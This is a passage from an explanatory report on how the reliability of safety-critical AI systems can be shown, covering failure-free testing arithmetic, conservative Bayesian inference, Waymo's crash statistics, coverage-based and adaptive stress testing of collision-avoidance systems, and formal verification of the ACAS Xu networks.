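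Some engineers responded by rejecting failure probabilities for design faults altogether. Others used the impossibility of a demonstration to defend standards that prescribe good practice and require no failure figure. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both in 2011, arguing that a claim that one set of practices is better than another is a claim about how often accidents will happen. That seems right, because without some estimate of frequency, no one can tell whether a demanding standard improves safety. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

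*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its safety level SIL 4 but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

It is more practical to design the whole system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. UK nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not let designers assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reduction in risk. Showing that an AI component meets the 1 in 10,000 level would take 30,000 trials.

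### Road deaths

Driving falls between the flight controller and the grid assistant, because fatal crashes are rare per mile but fleets cover a great many miles. In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the formula for failure-free trials to calculate that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate this low. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

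| US human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without such an event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Both columns use 95% confidence, and the mileages in the last column also give a car that is actually 20% better an 80% chance of passing. Those mileages are much larger because the test allows for deaths along the way and has to distinguish between two similar rates. For a car only 5% better than human drivers, the mileage needed to show a lower death rate rises to 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before a car goes on sale, at least for deaths and injuries. They added that the human death rate used for comparison changes over time, and was 1.73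 per 100 million miles in 1994.

### What prior evidence is worth

Before a driverless car goes on the road, its developers already have evidence from simulations, design reviews and tests of the parts. A Bayesian calculation can take this evidence into account. It starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the results of later tests.

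Most people cannot justify a belief in such detail, so they often choose a mathematically convenient curve. Zhao and colleagues warn that the answer then depends heavily on the arbitrary parts of the curve, because a test with few or no failures does little to correct them.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a statement that the assessor can defend before testing, such as "I am 90% sure that the grid assistant makes a harmful suggestion at most once in 100,000 requests". Infinitely many prior distributions fit this statement. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence after the test, and reports that confidence.

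For a failure-free test, this worst case is easy to picture. It places the 90% exactly at 1 in 100,000, the poorest performance that the statement allows. The other 10% goes just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable assistant is hardest to expose. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the better level (1 in 100,000) and p the required one (1 in 10,000), the confidence after n failure-free trials is at least

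c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Solving for n at c = 0.95 gives:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the assistant is ten times better than required needs only about a quarter of the original 30,000 trials, but must have good reason for that confidence. An assessor who starts out 95% confident of this needs no trials to show that the assistant meets the requirement, so the case then depends entirely on the assessor's prior belief.

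Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this starting confidence on parts that engineers can verify conventionally, such as a simple subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop. Assessors can then estimate it from past experience, using the share of similar subsystems that proved free of safety faults after passing similar checks. The grid assistant could have a load-flow check in ordinary code that blocks any suggestion that would overload a line. But the check and the agent may read the same breaker positions, so a wrong reading would cause errors in both. An assessor who overlooks this will start with too much confidence.

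A single failure also sharply reduces the confidence this method can guarantee. The method requires a lower limit on the failure probability, since no real system is perfect. Suppose this limit is 1 in 100 million and the assistant fails once in the 8,300 trials. The worst case now places the original 90% belief at the lower limit, where a failure is almost impossible, so the observed failure discredits that belief. The guaranteed confidence drops to about 0.2%. An assessor who finds this absurd has to justify a more detailed prior or run a much longer test.

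Even with this method, the most demanding targets require an impractical amount of testing. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, 90% prior confidence that the system is ten times better than the target reduces the 342,000 years of testing to about 95,000. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, a contributor who says such work is their own agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

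### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes a large field record of a learned system in a safety-critical role. According to its Safety Impact page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US areas through June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
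|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation, which is standard for counts of rare events. It treats the human benchmark rate as exactly known, so the intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for error in the benchmark.

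Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it is not enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. That figure applies only if there are no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo does not publish a separate result for fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a statistically significant one. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because the difference is large and injuries are common enough to measure.

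The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of about half.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo has to report even minor contact to the federal regulator, while people often don't call the police after a crash. Waymo adjusts the human rate of injury crashes for this by assuming that 32% go unreported, which raises the benchmark by almost half. Without the adjustment, the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74% rather than 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. Chance could explain the difference there only if the true human rate were less than about a sixth of the published one.

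Crash rates differ between districts, so Waymo weights the data on human drivers by where its cars drive. It cannot do the same for the time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual averages. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have also noted that the cars are restricted to pre-mapped urban roads. The claim therefore applies only to Waymo's present operational domain. The record also covers the whole service, including the staff who advise cars on request, so it doesn't give a failure rate for the neural networks alone.

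The required reliability also depends on which human drivers the AI is compared with. The average includes drunk drivers and old cars, and a buyer might reasonably expect a robotaxi to be safer than a sober person in a new car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Neither comparison isolates sober drivers.

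The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provides a more independent check, having analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, although its rate in Austin was higher than the human one. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a later period and a different outcome. The institute is not fully independent, since Waymo's page lists it among the research partners.

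The lower figure of 68% is consistent with Waymo's 82%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, after 7.1 million miles, with a reduction of 80% for crashes with a reported injury but only 55% for police-reported crashes in general. Waymo's advantage appears to be smaller for minor crashes, for which the human data are also least complete.

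### What an update does to the evidence

Strictly speaking, an update produces a new system, so the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero. Developers resist this because most updates are meant to remove faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could be arbitrarily worse than the old one, and they see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time. Retraining a neural network makes the problem harder, because it can change many weights at once and alter the response to inputs unrelated to the repair.

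Reliability growth models use test evidence from before repairs by extrapolating from the improvement so far. Further testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated mean time to failure grew by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a trend to their flight requirement. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to find.

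Zhao and colleagues consider two ways to keep some of the old evidence. If a conventional safety subsystem catches most of the network's errors, the whole car's failure rate may stay roughly constant when the network changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new network can make different errors that the subsystem may not catch. For larger changes, they extend conservative Bayesian inference to beliefs about how the old and new failure rates relate.

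Each update weakens the evidence from earlier testing, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old version met its limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The two doubts add up to at most 15%, so the probability that the new version meets the limit is at least 85%. After three such updates without fresh testing, this lower bound falls to 65%.

Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data for each release, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's effect on road safety so far. The pooled data provide much less evidence about the current release, and Waymo relies on a separate assessment before each release.

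Serious crashes are so rare that they can reveal little about a new release. Waymo's cars had three in 271.3 million miles, or about one every 90 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the new release is no worse, its cars would have to drive about 271 million miles, the length of the entire record, without a serious crash. At 4 million miles a week, the rate Waymo gave in an earlier edition of its figures, this would take well over a year, and there would be another release by then.

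More frequent events give an earlier warning. In four weeks at that rate, the fleet would have about 11 crashes with a reported injury if the crash rate were unchanged and about 22 if the update had doubled it, a difference that would usually be distinguishable from chance. Using these crashes to check for a change in deaths assumes that minor and fatal crashes rise and fall together, but an update could improve the car's behaviour in slow traffic while making it worse in the rare situations that cause deaths.

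## How are failures found before deployment?

Developers can measure how often an AI component fails by running requests drawn from the operational profile, but this is a slow way to learn how it fails. If the grid assistant makes a harmful suggestion once in 10,000 requests, a developer needs about 200,000 requests to collect twenty, and most of those may have the same cause. Another cause, responsible for a tenth of the failures, would produce only one harmful suggestion in 100,000 requests.

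Collision avoidance has the same problem. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, cite about six million simulated encounters between aircraft with a version of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, had a probability of about 1 in 5,700 per encounter. To study a hundred of these, an engineer would have to simulate more than half a million encounters.

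Developers therefore choose many of their tests deliberately rather than at random. They cannot estimate the failure rate in use from the share of these tests that the system fails, so they still need the random trials.

### Covering the operational design domain

One way to pick tests is to spread them over the ODD. Suppose the grid assistant's ODD has ten parameters, such as total load, the share of wind power and the age of the readings, and the developer divides each into five ranges. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. If a realistic simulation of each takes ten minutes, running them all would take 186 years on one computer and more than two months on a thousand. The developer would have to run them all again after every retraining.

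Pairwise testing requires only that any two ranges from different parameters occur together in at least one test. Ten parameters form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total. Each test covers 45 of these combinations because it sets all ten parameters at once. A standard construction covers all 1,125 in 50 tests, which take just over eight hours.

Those 50 tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as very high load, very little wind and readings almost a minute old. Three parameters have 125 combinations of ranges, and 50 tests can reach at most 40% of them. Covering larger groups of parameters closes this gap at a growing cost:

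| Groups covered | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2 parameters | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every 3 parameters | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every 4 parameters | 131,250 | 625 |
| Every 6 parameters | 3,281,250 | 15,625 |
| All 10 parameters | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, there is seldom a reason to test combinations of more than six parameters. In NIST studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two parameters triggered most software failures, and nearly all failures involved six or fewer. In several studies, tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. But this evidence comes from conventional software, where a fault often depends on a few conditions in the code. A neural network combines all its inputs to compute each output, so there is less reason to expect the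 same limit.

EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD but does not specify how a developer should demonstrate this. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method and try it on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that issues vertical advisories. They divide the altitude difference into 100 ranges, the vertical speed of each of the two aircraft into 32 ranges, and the time to closest approach into 60 ranges. With nine possible previous advisories, that makes 55,296,000 combinations.

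They then shrink this number. Treating the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory as single values leaves 192,000 combinations, and physics removes more. The aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, it can therefore come within 100 feet of a level-flying intruder's altitude only if the present difference is at most

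h = 100 + 53.3τ feet.

With ten seconds left, for example, differences above 633 feet drop out. Stefani and colleagues also remove encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416 combinations. The 1.97 million records they had from earlier projects covered 2,001 of these, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but the result shows that the size of a test set is a poor guide to its coverage. The method also lists the missing combinations for developers to run.

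Stefani and colleagues describe the reduction as conservative. That is true of the altitude limit, which depends on what the aircraft can physically do, but the other reductions are more doubtful. The intruder always flew level, so even full coverage would provide no evidence about intruders that climb or descend. The reduced test plan also omits states in which the aircraft is moving away from an intruder. Those states are safe only as long as the network does not tell the pilot to reverse, since that advisory could create a new collision risk.

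### Covering the inside of the network

A network may process two very different inputs alike and two similar ones differently, which coverage of the ODD does not reveal. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, as a counterpart to the code coverage that testers use for conventional programs. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input, and

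neuron coverage = activated neurons / all neurons.

The 10,000 images of the standard test set activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks that read handwritten digits. Unlike code coverage, this percentage left room for improvement, and *DeepXplore* included a way to generate inputs that raise it.

Neuron coverage figures vary widely between networks and thresholds. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and adds that unusual behaviour can still occur after coverage is complete. Researchers responded with stricter measures, which *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines. One divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside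 that range.

A stricter measure is useful only if tests with higher coverage also find more failures, and the evidence that they do is poor. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) found no correlation between coverage and faults across four collections of images and five networks. They point out that most studies in favour of coverage had used adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network. Errors and coverage rise together with those inputs but not with natural ones.

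Aghababaeyan and colleagues also counted faults more carefully than most studies do. Because a thousand misread images can have one cause, they grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault. The groups only approximate the actual faults, since nobody can locate a fault in a model's weights the way they can in a line of code.

What did go along with faults was the diversity of the test images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues described each image by a list of numerical features and measured the volume that the lists span:

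G = det(V Vᵀ),

where each row of V holds the features of one image. For two images whose lists have length 1, G is 1 − c², where c is their similarity. Completely dissimilar images (c = 0) give 1, images with a similarity of 0.9 give 0.19, and duplicates give 0. A tester can calculate this before running the network at all. However, the features came from a network trained on a large collection of labelled images, and the developer of the grid assistant would first have to find features that suit breaker positions and line currents.

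### Searching for the likeliest failure

Coverage methods choose their tests in advance. A search uses the result of each test to choose the next one, which is how Lee and colleagues' adaptive stress testing finds rare failures. A learning program controls the surroundings of the system under test, such as the wind or the other aircraft, and tries to make the system fail. Almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough, so the program looks for the likeliest path to a failure. It maximises

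p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

over all paths that end in a failure, where x is the disturbance at each step and s the state in which it occurs. A chain of three ordinary disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each (0.001 together) would outrank a single freak event with a probability of 0.0001.

Rewards turn this into a learning problem. At every step, the program's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The program also receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it ends safely. For aircraft, the miss distance is the distance between them at their closest point. A narrow miss therefore scores better than a wide one, so the program can improve before it finds its first failure. For the grid assistant, the miss distance could be the spare capacity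 of the most heavily loaded line.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) explains that ACAS X looks up its advisories in optimised tables, so the system under test was not a neural network. The method would work the same way on a neural network, because it needs no access to the system's internals. The prototype was a compiled program whose state was hidden, so the search could only choose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising moment and try another continuation.

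Each search started from one set of aircraft positions. For two aircraft, the positions came from a statistical model of US radar data, and each search ran 2,000 simulations. The simulated pilots followed every advisory exactly, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search controlled how they flew otherwise. It found a near mid-air collision from 18 of 100 sets of starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Lee and colleagues also ran ordinary random sampling on the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time, and it found none.

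The search picked the worst behaviour for each start, so the 18% is not a failure rate. The search is useful because it shows how near collisions can happen. In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Other near collisions required a pilot to manoeuvre hard against the advisory before obeying it, which pilots hardly ever do.

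The most important finding involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In the encounters the search found, all three aircraft got conflicting messages and the same instruction, and flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it. The search used no information about how coordination works, so its discovery of the flaw is good evidence that the method can expose real design flaws.

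A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails, which is useful for checking an update. From 2,700 starting positions, Lee and colleagues found 28 paths on which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They found 39 on which only TCAS failed. ACAS X failed partly because it alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alarms, which leaves less time to respond when aircraft climb or descend fast. ACAS X was safer overall, with 17% to 54% fewer near collisions in large simulations, but an average would not have shown the developers in which encounters the later alerts reduced safety.

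### Checking the simulator

A search in a simulator can reach failures by routes that do not exist in reality, so developers need to know how well the simulator matches the real system.

The basic check of a simulator is to replay recorded events in it. Suppose a grid operator replays 400 past switching actions, and the simulated line currents differ from the recorded ones by 2% on average. This average does not show how well the simulator recognises overloads, which is its main purpose. If 20 of the 400 actions overloaded a line and the simulator shows an overload for 17 of them, it misses 15%. With so few cases, the true share of missed overloads could be anywhere between 3% and 38%. Records of normal operation would not narrow this range, because dispatchers avoid overloads. For random behaviour, such as how pilots turn, developers compare frequencies instead of single events, and again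 have the fewest records of extreme manoeuvres. There is therefore the least evidence that a simulator is accurate in the situations that a search for failures targets.

Real trials fill little of this gap. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), developers fly a small number of scripted encounters, all of which allow the aircraft to stay safely apart throughout. These flights expose problems in the design and the test methods, but they are not meant to prove that the system is safe enough. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, also went through nine months of operational evaluation across the United States.

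When a simulated run ends in failure, an engineer can replay it and examine the data exchanged between the system and the simulator at each step. The fault is in the grid assistant if its suggestion was wrong for the readings it received, and in the simulator if the suggestion was sound but the simulated grid reacted in a way the real one could not. A second simulator, written independently, helps settle doubtful cases, although both simulators may share a mistaken assumption about the physics.

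Some failures found in simulation also begin with unrealistic situations. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in which one of two level-flying aircraft suddenly climbed or dived toward the other. They judged these to be even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the earlier warning that real pilots get of nearby traffic. In another case, they could not tell how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

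A simulator error that hides failures is much harder to notice, because it leaves no failed run to investigate. The simulated sensors in Lee and colleagues' study had no noise, so the search could not have found a near collision caused by a noisy reading, however long it ran.

### What MLEAP found on aviation cases

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find out which of the proposed methods work on real aviation tasks. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tested them on three tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding aircraft damage in photographs, and replacing the ACAS Xu tables with neural networks.

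The completeness of a data set is hard to measure. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) lists more than fifteen factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative, and none of the methods the consortium tried could isolate even a few of them. All gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret, and the methods tried on speech gave no helpful results. Part of the difficulty is inherent, because measuring completeness objectively requires knowing everything that can occur. Completeness also conflicts with representativeness, because a network needs more examples of rare cases to learn them than real use would supply.

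The consortium calculated mathematical bounds on how much a network's results could worsen on data it had not seen, which is a measure of generalisation. The bounds were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep ones. For example, a bound that permits an error rate of 100% would be correct but useless. In the ACAS Xu case, two attempts to compensate for unbalanced training data did not clearly improve generalisation.

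The robustness methods did better, at least when combined. Statistical tests were the easiest to apply but could only sample the possible inputs. Formal methods gave stronger guarantees, but mostly for inputs close to a given example. Field trials and expert judgement gave less confidence, and the consortium suggests considering them for less critical applications. The report for EASA also warns against stopping at a target such as 95% accuracy without examining the remaining errors.

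### What testing cannot show

A test covers one point, and the developer has to assume that the network behaves similarly nearby. VerticalCAS could pass one test in every range and still give a wrong advisory elsewhere in one of those ranges. For some networks, a mathematical proof can cover every point in a region.

Coverage also measures only the parameters that someone listed. If the grid assistant's ODD does not mention the software version of the substation sensors, a developer can reach 100% coverage by testing with a single version and not discover that the next version rounds its readings differently.

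A test that reaches a fault may not reveal it. Stefani and colleagues cite an older model of software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the error carries through to a visible output. Coverage guarantees only the first of these conditions, and even when all three are met, someone still has to recognise the error.

A search that finds nothing is ambiguous too. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the 82 two-aircraft searches without a near collision had failed to find one or none was possible from those positions. Similarly, a developer who has repaired every known failure cannot tell whether others remain. Planting known faults and counting how many the tests catch gives some idea of how thorough the search is, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

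## Can a neural network be proved safe?

Formal verification checks a whole region of inputs instead of one input at a time. An engineer states a property, for example that the grid assistant never suggests an action that overloads a line while total load stays within a given range. A program called a verifier then searches that region for an input that breaks the property. It either proves that none exists, finds one (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

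### A network small enough to check by hand

Most verifiers were first built for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive value unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Take a network with two of them and one input x between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

Testing a thousand values of x would suggest that y never exceeds 0.6, but could not rule out a spike between two of those values.

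Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The first unit's output is between 0 and 1. The second unit receives a value between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output is between 0 and 0.5. The difference, y, therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. Because this range extends above 0.6, the calculation cannot show whether y stays within the 0.6 limit. The range is too wide because the calculation ignores that both units receive the same x. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 for the first unit and at most 0.5 for the second.

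Case splitting removes the problem. If the second unit is off, x is at most 0.5 and y = x, so y is at most 0.5. If it is on, x is at least 0.5 and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So y never exceeds 0.5, which proves the property. If the property were instead that y never exceeds 0.4, the first case would contain a counterexample, such as x = 0.45.

Modern verifiers try to avoid the split by replacing each undecided unit with straight lines that bound it. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 for every x, and the two cases don't need to be checked separately. A badly chosen line gives a bound too loose to be useful. For example, ReLU(z) is also never less than 0, but that gives only y ≤ x, which allows y to reach 1.

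### Why the cost can grow exponentially

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so n units give up to 2ⁿ. A network with 300 ReLUs could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

A verifier can also split the input range into pieces and check each one. In the example, interval arithmetic succeeds once the pieces above x = 0.5 are no wider than 0.1, so five pieces are enough for that part of the range. But cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, and even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs.

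Real networks are often much easier to verify than the worst case, because most units are always on or always off within the region, like the first unit in the example.

### The ten properties of ACAS Xu

The field became well known through its work on ACAS Xu. The system's table of scores takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Developers first explored replacing the table with a single neural network, then switched to 45 small ones to make each lookup faster. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

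Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds as input, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (carry on), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with their verifier, Reluplex.

| | Property in plain words | Networks checked | Result |
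|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
| 4 | The same if the intruder is straight ahead and flying away, but more slowly | 42 | All proved |
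| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
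| 9 | A nearby intruder leads to "strong left" even if the last advice was "weak right" | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" (a second region and network) | 1 | Proved |

Reluplex proved the property in 130 of 171 combinations of network and property, refuted it in 36 and timed out on 5. It could do this because, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains, a network without its activation functions is a set of linear equations, which standard software handles well. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for such problems. It temporarily lets a unit's input and output violate the activation function, then repairs them, and splits the problem into cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Each split narrows the range of values other units can take, and splitting on about 10%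 of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Even so, proving property 1 took almost three hours per network on average.

The two refuted properties called for different corrections. For property 8, the counterexample was an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. For property 2, the engineers decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, so the property needed correcting instead. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn advisory they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away.

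### From the network to the aircraft

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output of a network, but a collision depends on a series of outputs, because the system issues a new advisory every second while the aircraft are turning. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analyses the closed loop, in which the network steers the aircraft and the aircraft's new position becomes the network's next input.

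They changed the system slightly, so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network. This leaves a finite number of inputs. They then worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Take every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left.
2. Calculate which states one second earlier could have led there under each advisory.
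3. Run the network on those earlier states, and keep the ones in which it really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which proves the rounded system safe, or until a path reaches back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where every encounter begins.

The proof failed. Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found encounters in which the aircraft also collide under the original system, without rounding. They had assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and immediately. These assumptions strengthen the refutation, because a system that fails under ideal conditions can't be called safe under worse ones.

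With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, the rounded system was proved safe. The same assumptions make this result weaker, because the proof does not cover an intruder that turns or a sensor with noise. It also checks for collisions only once a second. The networks came from an early prototype, so neither result establishes whether the ACAS Xu that aircraft will carry is safe.

Still, the closed-loop study is the more informative of the two. Adaptive stress testing could also have found such collisions, but it could not have shown that none remained at the restricted speeds.

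### What verifiers can do in 2026

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition, runs verifiers on the same tasks and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools and 3,373 tasks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses optimised straight-line bounds and, when these are too loose, splits the problem into cases. It settled 3,164 tasks (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. It settled all the tasks on small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, which make up almost a third of the total, and 91% of the rest.

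Verification tools have improved greatly on ACAS Xu. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 tasks, and allows 116 seconds per task. Three tools settled all of them, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out.

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved by the winner | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
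| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of the largest network, but some of these allow only a single pixel to change. It could not resolve 77 tasks on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more kinds of curved function than ReLU networks, and the transformer benchmark excludes images that were easy to verify.

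The 94% does not estimate the chance that a developer's own network can be verified, because a benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participating teams voted for it, and several of the networks are simplified versions of what engineers would use. The transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly, and the object detector is a well-known design with its main part replaced by a much smaller one. Stefani and colleagues are right that formal methods often struggle to scale to deep networks, although these methods scale much further than they did in 2017.

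### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, did so 94 times, or in about 3% of its answers. Agate had 955 such cases, which its developer blames partly on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is much harder to check, and for most tasks the organisers do not know the right answer. They therefore accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Two cases show how much this can let through:

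- SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, reports a property as proved when the search finds no violation. Its own description concedes that these results are unsound, but 204 of them counted as correct.
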